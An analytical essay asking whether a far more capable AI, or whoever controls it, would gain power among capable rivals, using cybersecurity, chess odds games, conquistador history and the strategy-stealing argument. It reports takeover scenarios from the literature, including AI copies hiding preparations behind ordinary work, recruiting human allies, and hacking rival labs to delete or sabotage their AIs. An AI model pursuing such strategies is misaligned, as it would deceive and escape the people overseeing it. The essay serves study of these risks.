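# Whether a much more capable AI would gain power among capable rivals, and what defensive AI in cybersecurity changes

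## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Much writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) relies on the claim that an AI far more capable than any other, or whoever controls it, would be able to decide what happens to everyone else. The claim matters to governments choosing whether to race for the lead in AI, to companies that build the strongest systems, and to researchers who study how an AI might escape human control. It is harder to assess when others have capable AI of their own and can use it to resist. Computer security is the most concrete place to examine the claim, because attackers and defenders already use AI against each other.

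People tend to bring one of two intuitions to the question. The first is that a far more capable actor would simply outwit the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put this bluntly in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner wrote of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert statements and finds much the same premise in two camps that otherwise disagree. One camp expects the first developer of such an AI to keep control of it and overpower everyone else. The other expects the AI to escape control and overpower everyone, including its developer. A third camp rejects the premise and expects AI to take over much human work without letting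 one actor prevail over all others.

The second intuition is that many capable actors would hold any one of them in check. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the hope that other AIs of similar strength, under human control, would "hem in" an AI whose own controls had failed. Bostrom does not endorse this idea, and replies that the other AIs might not stay under human control either and that AIs built from the same template might share the same flaw. Beren, an AI blogger who wrote about both intuitions in January 2026, is more hopeful, arguing that societies survive having criminals in them and that a population of AIs might survive a rogue member in the same way. This would require that attacking is not much easier than defending and that enough of the other AIs are aligned. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its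 developers or users intend, and misaligned if it does not.

The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to. The first is usually about a leader facing people with nothing comparable, and the second is about a leader among near-equals. The difficult case lies between them, where one actor is well ahead of rivals who are also very capable.

### Capability and power

Capability is how well an actor performs tasks, measured apart from the resources and permissions it holds. A comparison of two actors' capability would give both the same task, time, money and access. Resources are what an actor can spend or deploy, such as cash, computers, staff and weapons. Permission is what other people allow it to do, such as log in to the payroll system or command an army. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes that others oppose, and to keep doing so. An actor who gets only what everybody already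 wanted has shown no power, and a thief who empties one bank but is jailed within days had very little because he could not continue.

Two cases show how capability differs from power. A minister's adviser whose forecasts always come true may be the most capable person in the government, but has no power if the minister ignores every forecast. A ruler who plans badly and misjudges people can still have that adviser locked up, because the ruler commands a loyal army.

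Both cases can involve AI. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. The AI holds no office and owns nothing, but it runs the company. It differs from the ignored adviser because people obey it, though they could in principle stop. Sotala also points out that anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. In that case, the power comes entirely from permission and weapons.

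Wealth does not guarantee power either. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's work. He thought others were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal the world's resources and get away with it. The discussion concerned a team with a billion-dollar budget, and Christiano noted that even if the team's productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

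So capability is one ingredient of power. It can help an actor gather the others, but we need argument and evidence, rather than a definition, to judge whether it does so against determined opposition.

### A lead, and why it is not a comparative advantage

A lead is the distance between the most capable actor and the next. One can measure it in time (how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level) or in level (how much more the leader can do today). Converting one to the other requires knowing the pace of progress, because the same lead in time is a larger lead in level when progress is faster. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *d* months for both actors, and that the follower trails by *L* months. The leader's score is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's. With a lag of six months, the leader scores about 1.4 times as high if the doubling time is twelve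 months, and four times as high if it is three months.

Whether a more capable AI would gain power also depends on how capable its rivals are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates this with a scale of capability levels, with today's best AI at level 1. An AI at some much higher level, N, might well overwhelm a rival that still had today's systems. That does not mean it would overwhelm a rival at level N − 1, which is roughly where the rival would be in a close race.

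In economics, an actor has a comparative advantage in an activity when its opportunity cost is lower than its rival's, meaning that it gives up less of other things to do it. People sometimes use the phrase for an actor far ahead of the rest, but economists call being better at an activity an absolute advantage. Suppose that in one day the leader can find 12 software flaws or write 12 fixes, while the follower can find 1 flaw or write 3 fixes. The leader has an absolute advantage in both jobs. But the leader gives up finding one flaw for each fix it writes, while the follower gives up only a third of a flaw, so the follower has the comparative advantage in writing fixes. The leader has the comparative advantage in finding flaws, because it gives up one fix for each flaw, while the follower gives up three.

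An actor far behind at everything can therefore still have a comparative advantage in something, and no actor can have one in everything. Comparative advantage doesn't measure how far ahead anyone is. The theory explains why two unequal parties gain by dividing work and trading. But it assumes that the stronger party trades, and the dispute is about whether that party could seize what it wants instead.

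### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the standard term for an overwhelming lead, "decisive strategic advantage". An actor has one when its superiority, in technology and otherwise, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, takes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to mean the same thing by "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner by "decisive economic and military advantage". These phrases may describe something weaker, since a country can have robust military superiority and still be far from ruling the world.

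Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that one that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI system that could defeat one year's defences may be too weak for the next year's if defenders have improved.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine would qualify, and even a moral code could count if enough people followed it and enforced it on the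 rest. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind. Later writers often mean something narrower. For example, the AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* uses "AI singleton" for an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans.

A decisive strategic advantage is a position that an actor holds, while a singleton is a way of organizing the world, and either can exist without the other. States could create a singleton by treaty even if none of them could conquer the rest, and an actor could hold a decisive advantage and never use it.

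An outcome is unipolar if one actor shapes the future and multipolar if several do. Beren distinguishes multipolar worlds with a handful of strong AIs, which one could analyse as a game between known players, from those with an enormous number, which would behave more like a market or an ecosystem. A merger between two powers can collapse a balance among four, but would have little effect among millions.

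### Able to rule, willing to rule, able only to destroy

Whether an actor could dominate the world is a separate question from whether it would, and the two need different evidence. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats them as successive steps, in which an AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage and then uses it to cause a catastrophe. For its model, the paper assumes that the first step alone is not a major catastrophe.

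The usual historical illustration is the early Cold War. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes the years from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war. President Eisenhower refused, saying that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". It is doubtful that the United States could have won such a war outright, which weakens the example. A participant in Grace's reading group observed that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might also have survived the loss of a few cities.

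People are reluctant to stake all they have on an even chance of doubling it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that many such inhibitions would not carry over to artificial systems. Sotala adds that an AI need not wait until it is sure of winning. If a rival AI is also preparing a takeover, acting now with a slim chance of success may be better than waiting until that chance is even smaller.

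Pimpale would include willingness in the definition, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use is hardly an advantage. A terrorist group might be willing to use a germ that killed 99 per cent of humanity, but a democracy would not. This is a fair point, but intentions can change with an election or a coup, while the ability remains. Bostrom's definition, which concerns ability alone, is therefore more useful for asking what a lead makes possible.

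It is easier to destroy a society than to rule it. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An actor could reach that threshold and still be unable to govern the survivors, or even to survive. Mateusz's example of North Sentinel Island shows the difference between destroying and ruling on a small scale. Its few dozen or few hundred inhabitants have stone-age technology and have often met outsiders with violence. Any modern state could kill them all, but none has found an acceptable way to make them do what it wants.

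### Who the actor may be

So far, "actor" has covered both a misaligned AI working for itself and people who use an AI that obeys them, whether as a state, a company or a small group. These actors start with different resources. A state has an army, courts and the right to tax. A company may have the better AI, but it operates under the laws of a state that can raid its offices. A misaligned AI starts with no legal standing and has to get its resources from someone, though Sotala lists several reasons people might hand them over freely, including competitive pressure and misplaced confidence.

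Pimpale asks how long an actor would need to control a superintelligent AI to benefit from it, since a rogue employee might have it for a few hours and the leaders of a military coup for a few days. The type of actor also affects which methods it can use. Some capabilities work when everyone knows about them. A state, for example, can show that it has nuclear weapons and get what it wants by threatening to use them. Other capabilities work only in secret. Pimpale's example is a drone swarm hidden by an AI company, which is useless once the government learns of it. Companies and small groups mostly have to rely on secret methods, which do more harm because they bring no benefit unless they are used.

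Sometimes it is unclear which actor holds the power. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the guidance of a strategic adviser AI until it becomes the world's dominant power, partly because code written by the AI has been quietly sabotaging other people's AI projects. An outside observer would see a company taking over, and could tell whether Google or the AI held the power only if their goals conflicted.

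### Why computer security is the usual test case

Suppose a web server returns any file a visitor names without checking whether the visitor has a right to it. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens security. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, here the exact request that makes the server return its list of passwords. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, here a few lines of code that check the request. If an attacker knows about the flaw and the defender does not, it is called a zero-day, because the defender has had zero days to fix it. The danger continues after a patch is written, because everyone who runs the software still has to install it, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to learn where the flaw was. Defensive AI is AI that helps defenders find and fix flaws, detect intrusions and respond to them.

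The offence-defence balance is how easy a given kind of attack is to carry out compared with how easy it is to defend against. It can differ between kinds of attack. Bostrom imagines a future in which engineering a destructive microbe is cheap and protecting the environment from it is prohibitively expensive, and asks whether cyberwarfare or drones might turn out the same way. Beren guesses that the balance in computer security generally favours the defender, especially with AI security engineers, but that a superintelligence that had finished improving itself would probably be very good at attack. Economists model such contests with formulas called contest success functions, which give the attacker's expected success based on what each side invests.

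Discussions of AI and power return to computer security partly because an AI can act there directly. Pimpale notes that a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a bioweapon requires a laboratory, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. Another reason is speed. Beren considers how an AI with a lead of some months might stop its competitors from catching up, and finds most routes too slow. Elections happen every few years, and cornering a market takes a lot of capital. Breaking into a rival laboratory's computers could be quick, and the intruder could delete the rival's AI or plant small errors that degrade it unnoticed.

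Attackers and defenders also use similar tools. Both can use a program that searches code for flaws, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to fix them, so a contest between the two compares capability more directly than most contests do. The comparison is still imperfect, because the defender often has the source code and always has the right to change the system, while the attacker chooses where and when to strike and may need only one flaw that the defender has missed.

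## Does greater capability bring greater power?

A far more capable actor gains power over its rivals only if several other things are also true. Set out in full, the argument that it will has four premises:

1. The AI far surpasses everyone else at the tasks that win power.
2. Skill is what limits success at those tasks, and not materials, time or other people's consent.
3. Rivals cannot block the AI, by copying it or by combining against it.
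4. The AI can keep what it gains.

The same premises apply when a state or a company owns the AI and collects the gains. Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, an AI might design a much better missile and then wait three years for a factory to build it. It might trick a bank into a huge transfer and lose the money to a court order the next morning. Premise 3 depends mainly on what rivals do with their own AI, but we can test the others by looking at the leader and the work it has to do.

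All four are matters of degree, and extra skill can sometimes make up for a shortage of something else. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much skill it takes to replace a given amount of money, soldiers, time or goodwill.

### The tasks that win power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Carlsmith says that an AI has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". The paper's list of these tasks is a standard one and includes scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics.

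This definition includes the second premise as well as the first, because if a task grants power by definition, excelling at it must bring power. It doesn't settle which tasks fit or who gets the power. For example, a brilliant researcher in a company laboratory mostly makes the company richer.

Carlsmith expects AI to surpass people by a wide margin partly because of hardware. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, far more space than a brain has inside a skull. Carlsmith is more cautious about the popular comparison with other species, in which humans control what happens to chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. An uneducated human with no help from others would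 plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Faster thinking does not guarantee better results, because some tasks leave little room for improvement. Grace (2022) calls this room "headroom" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and forks can hardly be improved. Weather is chaotic, so even an excellent forecaster probably could not predict it much further ahead than people do now. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but she considers the question open.

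In a contest, success depends on doing better than the opponent. Either side can gain by improving, but if both improve, neither ends up better off. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with verdicts much as before. A reader of her essay replied that an AI only slightly better at business could outcompete most humans almost at once. That is right if the humans don't improve, but Grace argues that they will, and that the AI should be compared with a human who has the latest AI tools.

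Another reader objected that if AI is better than the human, a pair of AIs should beat a human paired with an AI. The history of chess supports this objection. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. But no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. So "humans with tools" may not stay competitive for long. However, this only helps the leader against rivals who keep humans in charge of every decision, and rivals can hand decisions over to AI too.

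### Planning far ahead

Strategy is the item on Carlsmith's list where a large advantage is most in doubt. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that skill brings diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future, because many agents are hard to predict and small surprises compound. Past some horizon, they argue, a sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone with a few rules of thumb.

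A toy calculation shows why. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster who starts with a thousandth of a rival's error will reach the same error after about ten more doublings, and so can predict only about twenty days further ahead with the same accuracy.

Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI engineers to be much more useful than AI chief executives. They ask us to compare a firm run entirely by AI with a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and they doubt that the first would have much of an advantage. In chess, a program can sacrifice its queen because it has checked the replies to every reply. A company that followed an AI's equally inexplicable ten-year plan would have to trust it blindly, and they find it unlikely that a savvy board would agree. (Sotala's adviser, whose advice has never been wrong, shows how a board might come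 to agree all the same.)

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and mayors about 0.6. Doctors scored about 1.2, although they earned only a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

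Leaders' scores on IQ-style tests are weak evidence of what a far more capable leader would achieve. They reflect whom boards and voters choose, and they cover only the human range. The argument from unpredictability is better, but it also has gaps. One reader pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. An actor can also do without long-range forecasts if it reacts to surprises faster than its opponents.

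Barak and Edelman accept that AI could excel at hacking, as well as at technological research and economic production, because these jobs do not require anyone to foresee the next decade. They expect defenders to benefit too, for instance by using AI to produce far more software with mathematically proven security. If they are right, a leader's advantage will be greatest in tasks whose results can be checked soon. Whether many such successes would give the leader power depends on what else it needs.

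### Materials, time and consent

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge other people accumulated and from the banks, roads and networks that let strangers cooperate. Someone twice as clever as Bob gets a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good.

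An AI slightly better than the best human should therefore not be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) uses the same history to show the delay between an idea and its use. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. During such a delay, a rival who knows the same science can work on its own weapon or defence.

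Software development faces far fewer physical obstacles, but it also has bottlenecks. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple model shows how a gain can shrink like this. Let coding take up a share *f* of the time needed for a release, and let AI make coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

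1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/2.8).

For this to equal 1.3, *f* must be about 0.36. Even if coding became instantaneous, releases would rise by a factor of only 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56. These figures are only illustrative, because the 180 per cent is the top of a range. The limit disappears if AI also takes over the testing, reviewing and deciding. The study shows that a large gain in one skill can bring a modest gain in results, but not that a leader with broader skills would face the same limit.

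Skill is less able to replace other people's consent. What a person can do today depends on whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them, and Grace notes that people could withhold all of this from an AI. If an AI's wages go to its owner, its work enriches the owner rather than the AI. People may also refuse to give an AI an important job because they cannot verify its goals, even if it would do the job well. All this limits a misaligned AI working for itself much more than a state or company that uses AI.

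Grace adds that cleverness does not seem to bring people much power. By her figures, someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and elected politicians are only a little cleverer than the people who elect them. She also notes that elephants do not rule gnats, though they are cleverer. One objection is that humans are too alike for us to learn much from comparing them. Grace answers that humans vary widely in performance, and that chess programs took about four decades to get from amateur level to beating the world champion. The objection still has some force, because no human has ever been able to do a year's research in a day, so we have no record of how much power that would bring.

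Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slight change to the x-risk argument removes them. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, which would put them in a stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. She regards catastrophe from AI as a reasonable concern, though not overwhelmingly likely.

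### Winning by numbers

If societies are powerful because they contain many cooperating minds, an AI could try to gain the same kind of power by running many copies of itself. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AIs no smarter than humans could defeat everyone else in this way. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By the estimates Karnofsky uses, the computers that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money and use it to rent computers to run more copies.

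This is a good answer to Alice and Bob, because a hundred million competent workers can do things that no single genius can, at least in work that needs only a computer. It is weaker on materials and consent, since the copies run on machines that somebody owns and could switch off. Karnofsky thinks the copies could get around this by recruiting human allies or by pretending to do ordinary work while they prepared.

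Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI risk, doubts that the copies would act as one. Different companies train their own AIs and adapt them to different jobs. Even identical copies might each act in their own interest, as identical twins do. Communicating and working together also take effort, usually more as the group grows. Barnett grants that AIs will get better at coordinating, but expects this to happen gradually enough for people to notice.

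Copies of an AI should cooperate more easily when a single company or state controls them all. But their advantage in numbers then comes largely from owning computers, and capability, as defined here, excludes such resources. A slightly less capable rival with three times as many computers could run three times as many AI workers, provided that each needs the same computing power.

Grace points out that corporations are already much more capable than any individual and pursue goals that are not quite those of society, yet have not taken over the world. Carlsmith attributes this to the limits that human abilities and values place on a corporation, which would not apply to one without humans. That is plausible, but it means that size and capability alone do not explain the danger.

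### How much material can skill replace?

Chess offers a rare chance to measure how many extra pieces make up for a gap in skill. Chess programs, called engines, beat any human from an equal start. To make the game competitive, people remove some of the engine's pieces before play begins, which is called giving odds.

Not long ago, a chess engine that gave a grandmaster an extra knight would usually lose. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes beating the engine Komodo convincingly with an extra knight, despite losing the first game after giving the piece straight back. Developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, then trained a neural network for odds games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), the network won 14 games and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

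The engine went on to play Awonder Liang (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025) and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Nakamura expected the extra rook to help more than it did (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025). Two larger events followed. In Jerusalem, the engine played slow games against strong club players and masters (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025). The other event, on Lichess, had a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which the engine gave a queen for a knight (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

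| Engine gives up | Opponent | Time per player | Result for the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Liang | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
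| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Only Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won the prize. Several other grandmasters tried and failed. So a big enough advantage in skill can make up for a serious shortage of material, even against experts.

How much of a handicap the engine can overcome depends heavily on time. Liang lost six of the ten fastest games, but won one and drew three of the four slower ones. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at rook odds, the difference between blitz and ninety-minute games is worth about 600 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses for ratings. A 600-point advantage gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−600/400)) per game, so a human who could just hold the engine level at blitz would score about 97 per cent with ninety minutes to think. In Jerusalem the engine was still playing at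 blitz speed, so more time for both sides might have helped the humans less.

The engine's skill makes up for its missing material only because its opponent makes mistakes, and this matters even more for the comparison with AI and power. The engine starts from a position that would lose against good play, then keeps the game complicated until the human errs. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores above 90.

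A rival with capable AI of its own should make fewer mistakes. The prize rules excluded anyone suspected of using an engine, because even an engine noticeably weaker than Leela would probably use an extra queen well. The results are therefore much better evidence about a leader facing unaided humans than about one facing near-equals.

Practice also helps the weaker side. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and said many earlier games against a related engine had prepared him. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win in an opening line about 250 years old. But a country that loses control of its government may not get a second attempt, as a chess player does even after fifty losses.

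The handicaps are also modest. By the usual count, each side starts with 39 points of material, excluding the king, and a queen is worth 9, so an engine that gives up its queen keeps about three-quarters of its material. By contrast, a newly built AI, or a small company that owned one, would start with a tiny fraction of the world's resources.

### Conquerors with small armies

History has cases with much more lopsided numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, collected three in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its enemies'.

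Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Just over two years later he had taken Tenochtitlán, the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at a meeting and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque helped draw up a Portuguese plan in 1506 to seize the key ports of the Indian Ocean, and had largely carried it out by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons.

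Kokotajlo doubts that equipment explains this. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would not have conquered Mexico. He credits the invaders' experience of this kind of campaign. They were good at judging whom to befriend, whom to threaten and when they could break a promise. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived, but he and his men learned quickly. This kind of strategic skill works without long-range forecasts.

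Cortés won with far more than 500 men, however. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spanish made up roughly 1 per cent of his side. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two armies may have been about equal. Cortés led a coalition of people who already resented Aztec rule, and then took the spoils. He needed their consent and had the skill to get it. The case is evidence that a capable actor can gain power without starting with great resources, but that it needs to draw on other people's.

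The other main objection, which Barnett made, is that Europeans conquered the Americas mainly because they brought smallpox and other diseases to which the native population had no immunity. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war. By some estimates, such diseases eventually killed 90 per cent or more of the native population. In Africa, where people did have immunity, Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

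Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. In America, he said, even the loss of nine-tenths of the population would only have reduced the odds against the victors from 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one. Barnett objected that a society that loses most of its people and leaders in a few years keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

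Barnett is more convincing on Mexico and Peru, since a tenfold fall in population can easily reduce organized resistance by much more than tenfold. Afonso's case is cleaner, but he achieved less, because he seized ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them. Still, the three cases show that someone who counts soldiers and money can badly underestimate a skilled attacker, especially when the defenders are divided and do not understand what they are facing. Rivals who build similar AI would understand it much better.

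### Keeping what one has won

The conquests took much longer to secure than to win. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler in Peru, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spanish also fought one another, and did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Afonso kept his ports for Portugal but lost his own position to political rivals at home.

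An AI might avoid some of these troubles. Wu suggests its parts could all share one goal, so it would have no disloyal generals. Barnett's doubts about copies that want things for themselves apply here too. Karnofsky describes how AIs might protect themselves from humans who wanted to switch them off. They would need some property under their control, enough weapons or human allies to make others hesitate to attack, and perhaps several hidden sites. That would secure their survival, as it does for many small countries, but ruling everyone else would take much more, particularly when some of the others have nuclear weapons.

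Barnett also gives a statistical reason to doubt that one actor would end up with nearly everything. Wealth among people, revenue among firms and power among nations roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few actors are very large and many are small. Even so, one actor rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total.

The largest of many actors would hold 80 per cent of the total only if the distribution of sizes were extreme. Suppose the second-largest actor is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of its size, and so on. The largest then holds 34 per cent of the total among ten actors and 19 per cent among a hundred. For it to hold 80 per cent, sizes would have to fall roughly as rank to the power 2.8. The largest actor would then be about seven times as large as the second and more than twenty times as large as the third.

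This argument's weakness is its choice of comparison. Firms and nations are run by humans of similar ability, and most grow at similar rates. Among species, however, humans have far more control over the planet than all the others. Inside most countries, one government has nearly all the organized force. People also sometimes seize power suddenly, and Barnett accepts revolutions as a relevant precedent. He puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10 per cent, and thinks it could be significantly higher in the very long run.

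The Pareto pattern is a reasonable starting point for a world in which several actors have similar AI and grow at similar speeds. It is of little use for predicting what happens if one of them starts to grow much faster than the rest. The outcome then depends on whether the others can catch up or join forces before the leader's share becomes too large to challenge.

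## Can the other actors copy the leader or combine against it?

Rivals can try to stop a leader from getting further ahead by copying its methods or by joining forces against it. Copying is simpler because it doesn't require rivals to agree on anything. In 2019, Christiano described the condition under which copying would be enough.

### Copying the leader

Christiano imagined that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. Humans might then hope to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future. This hope depends on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, humans with similar resources have an equivalent that would gain them about as much. For example, if the AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade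 the same way and pay the profits to its owners. Because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run, Christiano had in mind flexible influence, which they can use for whatever they later choose.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Take a two-player game in which both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same winning strategy, and they cannot both win. Christiano's assumption likewise requires only that humans could have chosen the AI's strategy from the start, not that they watch the AI and imitate it afterwards. One commenter mocked the idea with a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent and learns too late that the strategy was to shoot first, but under the assumption either gunfighter could have chosen to shoot first.

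The figure of 99 per cent comes from a proof by Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a total of 1 among the players based on those actions and possibly on some fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares.

Suppose there are 100 players, 99 humans and one unaligned AI. Each human can choose an action at random with the same probabilities as the AI. By symmetry, each player's expected share is then 1/100, so the humans' combined expected share is 99/100.

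The general proof works the same way. If the minority makes up at most 1/*k* of the players, the majority can form *k* − 1 groups of the minority's size and have each use the minority's strategy. These groups and the minority all expect equal shares, and *k* equal shares cannot add up to more than 1. The minority therefore gets at most 1/*k*, and the majority gets at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. The groups act independently, so the majority does not need to be better coordinated than the minority.

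A smaller majority has a weaker guarantee, and readers of Taylor's essay found symmetric games in which a majority's share falls. Suppose five players have $2 each and each picks red or blue. Each player in the larger group then pays $1 to each player in the smaller one. Two players who work together can always pick different colours. If the other three split two to one, one member of the pair loses $2 and the other gains $3, so the pair ends up with $5 of the $10. If the other three all pick the same colour, the pair does even better. The three players started with 60 per cent of the money and cannot end up with more than half. Copying the pair would help only two of them, because the third would then always be in the larger group and lose $2.

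### What copying requires

Symmetry is a strong condition because it requires a computer, a dollar or a soldier to be equally useful whoever controls it. Humans and their AIs must therefore use resources as skillfully as the unaligned AI does.

Copying the leader also requires that the two sides' goals call for similar kinds of influence. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips needs energy, money and computers, and so does almost anyone with other plans. But Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. People with other values could not use the same manoeuvres, though they might set up a different parliament.

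Taylor adds that what an actor should do depends on its position. A landlocked country, for example, cannot get rich from shipping the way a neighbour with a good harbour can. It would have to work out the general method behind its neighbour's success and apply that method to its own circumstances. Taylor does not think it is obvious how to do that.

A large lead in capability breaks the symmetry, because rivals cannot use a strategy they cannot find. Suppose the leader knows how to double its resources every year, while everyone else knows only methods that take two years. If the leader starts with 1 per cent of the total, its resources relative to everyone else's double every two years. It would match all the others combined after about 13 years and hold 99 per cent of the total after about 27, even though the rivals would have grown richer throughout. If the rivals found the better method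 after four years, the leader would stop gaining on them but keep the share it had reached, nearly 4 per cent.

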